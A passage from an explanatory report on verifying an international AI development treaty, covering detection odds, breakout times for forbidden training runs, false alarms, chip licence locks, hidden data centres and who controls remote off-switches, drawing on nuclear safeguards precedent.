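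### Does one slip expose the cheat?

Cankaya argues that an attacker must get past every layer of defence at every attempt, while the verifier has to succeed only once. This can strongly favour B. If three independent layers each miss half of A's attempts, all three will miss only one attempt in eight. If A has to open all 3,750 servers in the earlier example, with a one in 1,000 chance of leaving a mark on each, the chance of leaving at least one mark is about 98 per cent. Even if practice cuts the rate to one in 10,000, that chance is still 31 per cent. B benefits only if its inspectors find a mark and recognise what it is.

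The argument is much weaker when layers share a flaw. Suppose B's three layers send their results through the same model of signing chip, and there is a 20 per cent chance that A has a secret way to forge that chip's signatures. If A has it, all three layers fail, and otherwise they work independently as before. B's chance of catching A falls from 87.5 to 70 per cent. Adding more layers that use the same chip could never raise it above 80 per cent. Giving two of the three layers chips whose signatures A can't forge would raise it to 85 per cent.

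Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", but some could fail for the same reason. Network taps and power sensors collect different data, but both need trusted computers to analyse it, so a flaw in those computers could affect both. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are both less useful if A limits the violation to a small, loyal group. Baker and colleagues expect that AI may automate much of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could reveal a violation. That would weaken both of these layers, as well as any intelligence service's efforts to recruit the same people.

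Layers can also strengthen each other. A might build a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites, but Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have experience of doing this. A would probably have to hire one of them, and its staff could reveal the project. A calculation that treats the layers as independent would miss this and make B's system look weaker than it is.

### The cheat chooses the task

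Extra layers help only with the task they protect. A cheat will pick the weakest of B's four tasks, which is why Baker and colleagues judge the whole system by that one. Invented figures show how layers and tasks combine:

| Task | Chance that each independent layer catches A | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A: declared work is accurate | 60, 50 and 50 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 1.B: declared work meets the rules | 70 and 50 per cent | 85 per cent |
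| 2.A: no undeclared work on declared chips | 60 and 60 per cent | 84 per cent |
| 2.B: no undeclared chips | 30 per cent | 30 per cent |

A will probably build a hidden cluster, so B's real chance of catching A is about 30 per cent. If B has one more layer that catches half of all violations, using it on task 2.B raises that chance to 65 per cent. Using it on task 1.A would raise the chance of detection for that task to 95 per cent but wouldn't help B catch the hidden cluster.

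However, the task with the lowest detection rate is not always the most attractive to a cheater because, as Baker and colleagues note, a violation may be much more expensive in one task than in another. If cheating costs A an amount K whether or not B catches it, the condition for deterrence becomes d > (G − K) / (G + C). With G at 40 and C at 60, B would need a detection probability above 40 per cent if K were zero. If building the hidden cluster costs A 15, the threshold falls to 25 per cent, so the 30 per cent in the table is enough. Avenhaus reports a similar result from earlier work on arms control, that inspectors should concentrate on the places where cheating is most profitable.

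### The case for prevention

Deterrence fails if the gain from cheating is large enough. If the penalty C is fixed at 10, deterring cheating requires a 90 per cent chance of detection when the gain G is 90, and a 99 per cent chance when G is 990. Some people expect that the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI will gain a lasting advantage over all others. If they are right, that country might also escape punishment, so G would be enormous and C would shrink. Daley doubts that a country expecting such a victory would agree to monitoring. Gan finds that if two countries are equally advanced and any lead at all is decisive, no finite amount of monitoring deters cheating.

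A's loss from being caught can also disappear while the treaty is in force, for example if A is about to withdraw or already faces the heaviest sanctions B can impose. If G stays at 10 but C falls from 90 to 5, the detection probability B needs rises from 10 to 67 per cent. If C falls to zero, detection can't deter A at all. B can't install new monitors quickly, so a system that only just deters A in normal times will fail in a crisis.

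Monitoring can be enough to deter a government that judges the odds correctly but still leave B poorly protected against one that misjudges them. At the 32 per cent detection threshold in Gan's example, a country that tried to cheat would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 5 per cent at the start of the pause would take almost eight times as much monitoring, which the two countries wouldn't accept because it would cost more than the treaty is worth to them. On Gan's figures, the most monitoring both would accept catches about 49 per cent of attempts.

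Preventive measures don't depend on A fearing detection. A compliance-locked chip, which is built not to run unauthorised work, would in principle stop even a government that no longer cares about exposure. But a preventive measure has to withstand every method A can devise, and if it fails without leaving a trace, B may go on trusting it.

Imperfect protection can make deterrence easier. If a hardened enclosure lowers A's expected payoff from cheating by 5 when G is 10 and C is 90, it halves the detection probability B needs, from 10 to 5 per cent. This is a good reason to combine tamper-resistant hardware with inspections, even if A's laboratories can eventually open the enclosure. The enclosure helps little when the prize is decisive, because a reduction of 5 is small compared with a gain of 990.

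B cannot use a formula to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each number was a government's political judgment about how much uncertainty it could accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

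## How quickly must cheating be detected, and what if the alarm is ambiguous?

Even if State B is almost certain to catch State A cheating eventually, it may do so too late to stop A from finishing a forbidden model. B therefore needs a deadline for detection as well as a high probability of it. Nuclear inspectors have worked with such deadlines since the 1970s.

### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't use civilian nuclear material to make them. *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* is the model for the IAEA's agreements with these countries. Its paragraph 28 sets the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use to make weapons or for an unknown purpose. The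 objective does not require inspectors to stop a diversion.

The IAEA then put numbers on "significant" and "timely". Its 2022 glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. It is 7 to 10 days for plutonium that is already metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built the facilities, tested the process and made all the other parts of the bomb.

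The deadlines follow from the conversion times. The IAEA's 2001 glossary set a goal of one month for detecting the loss of separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in used fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium. The agency has since moved to plans tailored to each state.

A month for detection is longer than the 7 to 10 days that plutonium metal would allow, partly for practical reasons. An IAEA booklet from the early 1980s explains that to count all of a plant's material, the operator must stop production and clean out the equipment, which can take more than ten days. Most operators would accept one or two such counts a year. Between counts, the agency relied on seals, cameras and partial counts, and it kept inspectors on site continuously at some larger plants.

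An AI treaty would need its own version of each figure:

| Nuclear safeguards | What the parties to an AI treaty would have to decide |
|---|---|
| 8 kg of plutonium is a significant quantity | How many operations make a significant violation |
| Plutonium metal becomes bomb parts in 7 to 10 days | How long A would need to train the forbidden model |
| The state has prepared everything else in advance | Whether A already has the code, the data and a partly trained model |
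| Inspectors aim to notice within a month | How soon B must notice |

### How long would a forbidden run take?

Breakout time is the time a state needs to complete a significant violation once it starts. For a training run, it is the number of operations divided by the speed of the chips:

breakout time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, together they perform about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day. They need about 29 days for 10^25 operations and 289 days for 10^26. More chips shorten both times in proportion:

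| Chips | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 30,000 | 10 days | 96 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3 days |

The calculation assumes that the chips never stop, that A has its software and data ready, and that a large cluster is as efficient as a small one. In practice, a million chips working on one model would lose some time exchanging data, so the time in the bottom row is too short.

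But A may not have to start from nothing. Under a limit of 10^26 operations, A could openly train a model with 9 × 10^25 and then secretly add a little over 10^25 more. With 30,000 chips, the secret part would take about ten days instead of 96. Similarly, a state that already has plutonium metal needs far less time to build a nuclear weapon than one starting with low-enriched uranium.

Better algorithms shorten breakout time by reducing the operations needed to train a model of a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now, and 10,000 chips could train it in 48 days instead of 289. A year later, the same chips could train it in about eight days.

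Both later runs would also be under the limit, so A could carry them out legally. Lowering the limit to 10^25 would cover more models, but it would also cut the breakout time on 30,000 chips from 96 days to ten, so inspectors would have to detect cheating faster.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on computing or on AI capabilities can hold indefinitely. They suggest using verification to watch the most advanced systems, so that states can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If states needed more time to prepare, they could restrict chip production and perhaps large experiments with algorithms, though Baker and colleagues describe this as costly.

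### What has to happen before the run ends?

After noticing a problem, B must still analyse the evidence, hear A's explanation, inspect the site, establish who is responsible and respond. Suppose A starts a 96-day run on 30,000 chips just after sending a monthly report. B may wait 30 days for the next report, then spend seven days analysing it, 14 waiting for an explanation, 14 arranging and carrying out an inspection, and 21 deciding what to do. These steps take 86 days in total, leaving ten for the response to take effect before the run ends.

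With 100,000 chips, A would finish on day 29, before the next report arrived. Daily reports would let B notice on the second day, but the other steps would still take 56 days. Baker and colleagues argue that checking ten times as often usually costs about ten times as much, and that saving a few hours is hardly worthwhile when clarification and political discussion take days.

Rules agreed in advance can shorten the slower steps. For routine inspections, the IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' notice at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere, although it may make some visits unannounced. It must consult the state before a special inspection, which can go beyond the usual places and records. In an emergency, paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/153 allows the IAEA's governing board to call on a state to act without delay, even while the two sides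 are in a formal dispute. Without a similar rule in an AI treaty, A could use up the breakout time arguing about access.

The inspected state could also provide evidence during a run. Daley calls for continuous attestation, or at least attestation during training, and for a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

### What if the model already exists?

Copying a model takes far less time than training it. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer one terabyte of model weights in about 13 minutes. No inspection schedule could give B useful warning of copying, and B could never be sure it had found every copy.

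Changing a finished model can be almost as quick. A might retrain a permitted model slightly to remove its safeguards. If that took 10^23 operations, the 30,000 chips would finish in a little over two hours.

Running a model is different because the activity continues. If A secretly uses thousands of chips to run a forbidden model for millions of users, B can still prevent most of that use even if it takes a week to discover it. But a small team might need only a few chips to use the same model for a cyberattack. Baker and colleagues expect that such small uses could fall within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors, and that too few people would know about them for interviews or whistleblower programmes to be reliable. They think on-chip features or network taps might work, for example by keeping the weights encrypted so that only monitored chips could read them.

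Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without any new training if its owner lets it use more computing power on each answer. A breakout time based on training would not account for this. For copying and small-scale use, B must rely on keeping the weights where they are, because it will not have weeks to react.

### What does a failed check mean?

If B re-runs a sample of A's work and the result doesn't match A's record, A may have falsified the record, but a chip error or a bug in either side's software could also have caused the mismatch.

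Random hardware errors are unlikely to explain frequent mismatches. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found upper limits of one and 30 memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. Even at the higher rate, counting each chip as one device, 30,000 chips would have about eight errors a year. B can repeat the calculation to rule out an error in its own equipment. If the error was in A's chip, the mismatch will remain, but B can compare the number of mismatches with the number expected from random errors.

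Other innocent causes are more common. The IAEA booklet reports that numerous anomalies and inconsistencies arose every year, usually because of printing errors, measurement errors, instrument failures or problems of interpretation, and that inspectors had resolved every one. That record was falsely reassuring because it covered only the sites inspectors knew about. The later discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states led the agency to strengthen its inspections in the 1990s, according to the IAEA's 2022 glossary.

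Imprecise measurement also causes ambiguity. The same glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1 per cent for a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. If the plant handles 800 kg, the uncertainty is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. As data centres grow, AI treaties could face the same problem. On 30,000 chips, a meter accurate to 1 per cent leaves about 3.8 × 10^24 operations a year in doubt, far too few for a run over the limit. On a million chips, it leaves 1.3 × 10^26 in doubt, which is enough for such a run.

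Even an accurate test will produce mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. For sampling, the IAEA's 2001 glossary treats a 90 per cent detection probability as high and usually allows a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent or less. Suppose B reviews AI clusters with a test that has those two rates. Out of 10,000 reviews, 100 involve a violation:

| | Violations | Honest clusters | Share of alarms that are real |
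|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 100 | 9,900 | – |
| Alarms after the first test | 90 | 495 | 15 per cent |
| Alarms after a second, independent test | 81 | 25 | 77 per cent |

After one test, fewer than one in six alarms are real, so B would be wrong to accuse A on that evidence. The second test makes an alarm far more convincing but causes B to miss nine more violations. It must use different evidence, because a software bug that caused the first false alarm would probably cause another if B repeated the same test. According to the IAEA booklet, inspectors' actual false-alarm rate was far below 5 per cent because they followed up each anomaly before drawing a conclusion.

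False alarms also weaken random sampling. In the earlier example, 3,000 checks had a 95 per cent chance of finding fraud that affected one record in 1,000, but only if honest records always passed. If one honest record in 1,000 also fails, B should expect about three failures when A is honest and six when A is cheating. The actual number varies by chance, so the two cases are hard to tell apart. If B investigates whenever it sees six or more failures, it will investigate an honest A about 8 per cent of the time and a cheating A only 55 per cent of the time. Reducing innocent failures may therefore help B more than adding checks.

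### From alarm to attribution

Cankaya warns that a state will be harder to deter if it can explain away evidence of cheating as a malfunction, but that the agreement will collapse if the other state treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what usually causes false alarms. The two states would also agree on a series of steps, each with more disclosure and investigation than the last, that reliably ends in a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating. They could use the same procedure when a protective enclosure erases its keys by mistake.

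Baker and colleagues list five possible responses, in rising order of cost and severity:

1. B asks A for an explanation. A permanent commission of experts from both sides could handle such questions, as in past arms-control agreements.
2. B investigates the suspicious site more closely, for example by checking more chips or interviewing more staff. Nuclear inspectors sometimes repeat a plant's entire inventory.
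3. A accepts more intrusive checks. Automated tests may reveal more than "pass" or "fail", and people may read A's confidential declarations. A's own employees would do this first, and B's inspectors only if necessary.
4. A switches off some or all of its declared clusters while B investigates.
5. B and its partners impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability, so that A can't build up a serious violation from many small, ambiguous ones.

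Only the fourth response, a pause, is sure to stop a run on declared chips while the investigation continues, and it would not stop a run on a hidden cluster. If the breakout time is 96 days, B has time to start with questions. If it is ten days, B may have to ask for a pause almost at once, when the alarm is still more likely to be false than real. Pausing only the suspect cluster would limit the cost to A. At $2 an hour for each chip, the rental price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100, stopping 30,000 chips would cost about $1.4 million a day, while stopping four million would cost $192 million a day.

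B may not need to prove that A cheated. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's board can act when the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, although the board must give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it. The booklet lists cases that could justify such a finding, including restrictions on inspectors or their equipment. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation of its procedures. A would then gain little by blocking an inspection until the evidence had disappeared.

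If the evidence does show cheating, B still has to work out who was responsible. A company might have trained the model without its government's knowledge, or a customer might have misled the cloud provider. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations, since they should usually notice them before an international verifier does. B could then treat a provider's report as evidence against the customer, and its silence as a sign that the provider may be an accomplice. Reports are weaker evidence if A's government supports the violation, because it can report a company as soon as inspectors get close, so a report made before the first inquiry would be more convincing.

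### After detection

*After Detection—What?*, a 1961 article by the American strategist Fred Iklé, argues that detecting a violation is not enough, because the political and military consequences determine whether the violator gains from it. The IAEA booklet similarly concludes that detection may not be a meaningful risk to a state that doesn't expect effective sanctions.

The IAEA can do little to punish a state. Its board can cut off assistance, report the violation to the UN Security Council and demand that the state correct it. The agency can also suspend the state's rights as a member. According to the booklet, the reactions of individual countries were likely to matter more. It describes the collective sanctions against Italy in 1936 and Southern Rhodesia in 1968 as not very effective, and reports that states were very reluctant to say in advance how they would punish a violation.

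Daley wants the parties to an AI treaty to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. Baker and colleagues' list of responses also includes export controls, ending security guarantees, and cyber or military attacks. States may find it easier to agree on mild, early steps, such as automatic inspections and short pauses, than on punishments. A compliant state also needs those early steps most urgently during a short breakout.

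If B can't make A stop, it can try to catch up. Suppose B has the same number of chips, similar software and a model that needs the same 96 days of training. If B starts its own run on the day it discovers A's, it will finish as many days behind A as it took to notice. Discovering the run on day 10 instead of day 86 would therefore cut A's lead from 86 days to ten. Early warning would be valuable even if nobody enforced the treaty, as long as a short lead wasn't decisive, but a race to catch up might itself be dangerous.

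A good chance of detection may also persuade a state to leave a treaty openly instead of cheating. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice of withdrawal, and the booklet predicted that such a notice would attract attention and possibly severe penalties. If A gave three months' notice under a similar AI treaty and obeyed the rules until the notice period ended, B would have about 90 days to prepare before the run began, which is more warning than B would get from catching a secret run of 29 days.

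### Would states want the warning?

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring, but would not have to limit AI development. Each would have warning of the other's runs. This could appeal to both countries if they expect AI development to continue, don't believe that a small lead will last, and would lose more from an emergency race to catch up than they would gain from secrecy.

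The bargain is less attractive to a country that is ahead and expects its lead to become permanent, though its rival would welcome the warning. Either country's view could change, since progress in AI can alter how decisive they expect the race to be.

Faster detection can discourage participation. Daley warns that a series of simple compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing is. Daily reports would reveal more of this than monthly ones. A might respond by restricting the data, which would leave B less certain and give the treaty's opponents in B's government a reason to demand more intrusive checks. Daley proposes designing the monitoring system so that A can confirm what the system collects, keeps and discloses, and having both countries test in advance how quickly it gives warning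 and how much it leaks. A group of scientists did similar work for nuclear tests, spending two decades developing and testing monitoring methods. Daley thinks AI will need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin before the two governments agree on a treaty.

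## Which verification tasks need tamper-proof hardware?

A broken seal helps State B only if an inspector finds it before State A has finished cheating. Inspectors who visit a data centre every month should have time to find tampering during a 96-day training run. But they can't inspect chips that A has moved to a secret site. Those chips would have to block the forbidden work without outside help, even if A had unlimited time to attack them.

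The protection B needs also depends on how many chips A must break into. Aarne and Petrie point out that A would have to compromise many chips to break rules on AI development, but only a few to retrain or run a model illegally. Copying a powerful model out of the protected system might take just one. Random inspections are likely to find tampering with thousands of servers but could easily miss tampering with one, and A would already have the copy by the time B found it.

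### The weakest protection for each task

The table gives the weakest protection that could be enough for each task. The requirements for recording work and for locking chips at hidden sites come from Baker and colleagues. The others are inferences from how many chips A would have to attack and whether inspectors could return.

| Task | Weakest protection that could be enough | Reason |
|---|---|---|
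| Record what declared chips did (1.A and 2.A) | Tamper-evident | A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks, so inspectors have many chances to find damage |
| Run B's secret test on A's model (1.B) | Tamper-evident, if B can write a new test | A break-in spoils one test, and B can repeat the evaluation with another |
| Keep declared chips at their declared sites (2.B) | Tamper-evident | Inspectors can count the chips and check their seals and serial numbers |
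| Stop a smuggling ring from using stolen chips | Tamper-resistant | The ring ignores seals, but the lock has to withstand only the ring's skills and budget |
| Stop A from copying a restricted model | Tamper-proof | One break-in may be enough, and B can't undo the copying |
| Stop forbidden work on protected chips at a hidden site (2.B) | Tamper-proof against an open adversary | No inspector will see the damage, and A can keep trying |
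| Find a hidden cluster of unprotected chips (2.B) | No chip feature is enough | The hidden chips have no lock, and the protected chips know nothing about them |

The tamper-evident entries assume that inspectors can return quickly and that A still fears them. If A could finish a run in ten days, monthly visits would be too slow, and B would need more frequent visits or continuous monitoring by cameras and guards. If A no longer feared inspectors because it was about to leave the treaty, only a lock it couldn't break would stop the run.

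### Hardening in stages

Baker and colleagues require secure boot to be at least tamper-evident because system software controls what a chip records. If A could replace that software unnoticed, the chip could leave a forbidden run out of its log and sign the rest as usual. A must also be unable to read or overwrite the chip's private key without leaving evidence.

Some tampering leaves no physical mark, such as switching off a secure boot feature that the manufacturer made optional. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to expose this. For example, B could compare the work a chip has recorded with the total it could have done, or the chip could need regular licences to keep working.

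CNAS proposed moving in stages from firmware licences on exported chips to tamper-evident and then tamper-proof chips, with each stage in use while engineers developed the next. The US government could permit exports to riskier places as the chips' security improved, and could offer a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips. Manufacturers could also build in security features before any government needed to use them.

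Even a firmware licence is useful for export control, since a smuggler may not know how to remove it. It protects much less well against the specialists of a state under inspection. For a treaty, tamper evidence matters more, because the inspected state has agreed to admit inspectors and wants to appear compliant.

Ideal protection against a state that fears exposure would take two to five years to develop, according to the full CNAS report of January 2024. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites this estimate. In November 2025, MIRI knew of no significant progress since the report and thought the work would still take two to five years. Manufacturers would then need more time to produce the new chips or add protection to old ones.

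### How a compliance lock works

O'Gara and colleagues describe AI chips that can operate only with a cryptographic licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design for such a lock:

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero, and it can't do useful work.
2. The chip generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. Its owner sends the nonce to the licensing authority.
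3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the chip stops until it receives a new licence.

The nonce prevents A from using the same licence twice. The technique is called offline licensing because the chip doesn't need an internet connection; the owner can carry nonces and licences on a storage device. In a version that Baker and colleagues describe, B would use signed records of the chip's work to decide whether to renew a licence, and a chip without a licence would slow down instead of stopping.

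A chip needs permission to continue because B cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a disconnected chip in an unknown place. However, the lock takes effect only when the chip's allowance runs out. If 100,000 chips each had a 30-day allowance, A could stop cooperating and still finish a run of 10^26 operations, which would take 29 days. With a seven-day allowance, the chips would complete about a quarter of the run.

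In Petrie's design, switching a chip off also cancels its allowance, so A couldn't unplug a licensed chip and use it elsewhere without a new licence. But after a power cut, a law-abiding data centre would also have to wait for new licences. Petrie suggests planning for emergency delivery by satellite or on physical storage devices.

A more elaborate lock could check the computation as well as the licence. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that run only approved models, or that block large training runs without specific authorisation. They don't think a chip could recognise malicious use in general. For example, a search for weaknesses in a computer system is the same computation whether the user wants to repair the system or attack it.

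### Where to put the lock

The main proposals put the lock in different places and expect different attackers:

| Design | Location of the lock | What A must defeat | Attacker assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licence in firmware | Security hardware that chips already have | Possibly a single weak point | Someone evading export controls, without advanced physical attacks |
| FlexHEG | A guarantee processor sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip | The enclosure, before it erases its keys or disables the chip | States, though early versions would need inspections |
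| Embedded security blocks | Thousands of small circuits spread through the AI chip | Most of the blocks on each chip, or the licensing system | A secret non-state project with $1 billion; a state attacking openly is the "ambitious" case |

Petrie, who also worked on flexHEG, had earlier proposed the firmware licence as the fastest option. The newer design tries to remove the firmware licence's single weak point. Each block checks its own licence and controls a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as sending data in the right direction. Cutting out the blocks would therefore break the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5 per cent to the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

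Using many blocks can make physical attacks impractical. If A has to alter 5,000 blocks, and each alteration has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the chip working, fewer than 1 per cent of the chips would survive all 5,000 alterations. A would also have to repeat the work on every chip it wanted to use.

The calculation doesn't apply if all the blocks share a flaw. If A steals the authority's private key or learns to forge its signatures, every block will accept A's licences. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips and mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including some that don't rely on cryptography. Petrie estimates that an attacker could guess a licence for one of these simpler blocks in about a year.

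Petrie mainly aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so the design could succeed even if A unlocked a few. It would protect well against a large training run but not against theft of a model from one chip. The $1 billion budget matches RAND's limit for an OC5 operation, but a state could also have secret codebreaking methods and help from the chip's designer. Petrie proposes countermeasures to these advantages but reports no tests on a manufactured chip.

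FlexHEG is meant to withstand tampering by states, but Aarne and Petrie say its enclosure couldn't at first be considered perfectly tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access. They propose that inspectors check randomly chosen devices. Early flexHEG devices could therefore do the tasks in the first table that need only tamper-evident hardware, but B couldn't rely on them to stop forbidden work at a hidden site.

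### Clusters that nobody has declared

Even a perfect lock on every monitored chip would tell B nothing about a secret cluster of chips without locks. B needs a registry of chips and their owners to look for those. According to Aarne and Petrie, states could do without a registry only if all of these conditions held:

- The protected devices are perfectly tamper-proof and disable themselves permanently after any tampering.
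- They can block every violation, so nobody needs to identify and punish an offender.
- Nobody is worried about violations on unprotected chips.

They think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when states first rely on the technology. Their registry would include chip factories and some manufacturing equipment as well as chips and data centres, and inspectors would randomly visit all of them. Protected chips could also record when they were switched on and off, and the owner would have to explain any gaps, since A might tamper with the chips during those gaps.

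Baker and colleagues propose tracing random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. These custody checks would make it harder to divert large numbers of new chips. Existing chips are more difficult to trace because B would have to reconstruct where they had been.

The records are incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers can identify which companies own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, but about a million chips would still be unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, though some of the missing chips are probably broken or scattered among many owners. The limit is too high to reassure B, because 3 per cent of those chips would supply the 30,000 needed for the 96-day run, if they were as fast as the chips in that example.

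### Searching for the missing chips

Larger data centres are easier to find. According to MIRI's draft, those with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. The draft gives no firm judgement on 1,000 chips, and says clusters of fewer than 100 would probably be quite difficult to find. *How to Catch a GPU* is more cautious about sites that a state deliberately conceals. It describes a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s as difficult to hide, but suggests that inspectors couldn't rule one out with full confidence.

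Satellites can spot the construction of a data centre and its power supply. Scher and Thiergart warn that satellites may not distinguish a data centre from other industrial buildings, and are unlikely to show whether it contains AI chips. Infrared images could help, because a building full of constantly running chips may stay at a steady temperature all day. Geophysical sensors already detect some underground construction.

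A could also build underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a hidden site could support training on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, though only under demanding conditions. No single detection method would rule this out. B would have the best chance of detecting the site during construction, when it could combine satellite images with supply-chain records, and might later notice maintenance work. A could reach its equipment more easily in a mine or excavated cavern, and could disguise the construction as mining or civil engineering, but the finished site might be easier to detect than one underwater.

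Cankaya's low-trust design does not cover undeclared data centres, so its monitors could show that A is following the rules at its declared data centres while A trains a forbidden model elsewhere. B would need a separate method for task 2.B before it could conclude that A was obeying the treaty.

MIRI's draft makes this search a central part of the treaty. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. MIRI set its limits to exclude most household and personal use. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, bring them under monitoring and submit a register of their locations and chips. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified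 its destruction.

The parties would supervise new chips from the factory onwards and stop production wherever they couldn't monitor it. To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, power data, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, then send inspectors to suspicious sites. Inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none had become a data centre, because smelters have similarly large power connections.

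The plan would cover far more than a registry of new chips, but parts of it look optimistic. The 120-day deadline applies to every cluster above the limit, yet MIRI expects in an appendix that registering the smallest ones will take until the second year. The draft also bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the limit in A and B's treaty. By MIRI's figures, 1,000 H100s could reach that total in 12 days, and MIRI isn't sure inspectors could find a cluster of that size. MIRI acknowledges that a state could undermine the search on its own territory, and relies on other countries' intelligence services and short-notice inspections to discourage this.

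### What about the chips already in use?

Replacing existing chips would be extremely expensive. As an illustration, Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s would cost $120 billion. By an estimate they cite, Nvidia shipped about that many data-centre chips in 2023, but four million is only a fraction of today's stock. Replacing all 20.2 million chips in the more recent count at the same price would cost about $606 billion, although many are cheaper models or will soon wear out.

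Waiting for old chips to wear out would cost less, but they would remain usable in the meantime. MIRI's draft rejects the argument that new, monitored chips will soon make the old ones unimportant. The risk depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the world total. If A keeps 30,000 old chips working, it can still train the forbidden model in 96 days, however many new chips other countries install.

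A software update can't solve the problem either, because owners could refuse to install it. MIRI suggests bundling chip-tracking software with essential security patches, but expects this to work mainly on individuals and not on state projects.

Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census based on manufacturers' records, then recall some chips to add protection. They expect the census to find most chips fairly easily, since a few multinational companies own the vast majority. The census couldn't prove that a government had no secret data centre, because the government might make companies falsify their records. For older chips that B can find, sealed server enclosures or external monitors may be cheaper than replacement. If monitoring isn't good enough, MIRI's draft would require the owner to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stay off.

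### Who controls the off-switch?

If a remote lock gives B control of the licences for A's chips, B can refuse to renew them during a trade dispute or just before a war. A's companies and armed forces might lose their AI systems within days, even if A had obeyed the treaty. Criminals or a third country could cause similar damage by destroying every copy of the licensing key, which Petrie warns would disable the chips permanently. Longer licences would give A time to respond, but they would also let A train for longer after breaking the treaty.

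Petrie and Baker et al. both propose requiring approval from several parties, but this doesn't solve the problem when there are only two. If every licence needs both signatures, B can still shut down A's chips by refusing to sign. If either signature is enough, A can license its own forbidden run.

Adding other countries reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose A, B and three other countries each hold a key, and a licence needs three signatures. A can sign for itself, so three of the other four would have to refuse to shut A down. But A would need only two accomplices to license a forbidden run. Requiring four signatures would raise that to three accomplices, but it would also let two countries shut A down.

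MIRI's draft would let an Executive Council disable chips remotely if the parties couldn't verify compliance. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and its active decisions would need both countries' agreement. Each could presumably block a shutdown of its own chips, so the off-switch would be useful mainly against other countries.

Aarne and Petrie distinguish this kind of discretionary power from a fixed set of rules that applies equally to every chip. Under fixed rules, B couldn't single out A's data centres. The parties would still have to decide who could change the rules. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring consensus or a large majority for any change, with a basic set of rules to fall back on.

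A could also issue its own licences while B watched. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, only a few of A's chips could approve licence requests, and B would know where those chips were and monitor all their communications. B could see if A was licensing more chips than it had declared, but couldn't turn chips off by refusing a licence. A would keep some backup licensing chips in highly secure places in case someone sabotaged the others. This arrangement would give B evidence of hidden chips only if those chips had locks that A couldn't remove.

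## How can equipment resist or reveal physical tampering?

The locks and records that State B relies on are of little use if State A can open a server without B finding out. Suppose one of A's servers, with eight AI chips and a security chip that signs records of their work, is about to leave the factory. Inspectors from both states watched technicians assemble it, so B knows it was intact when the lid closed. After that, B depends on the protection around the electronics and on what its inspectors find when they next see the server.

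### The seal on the lid

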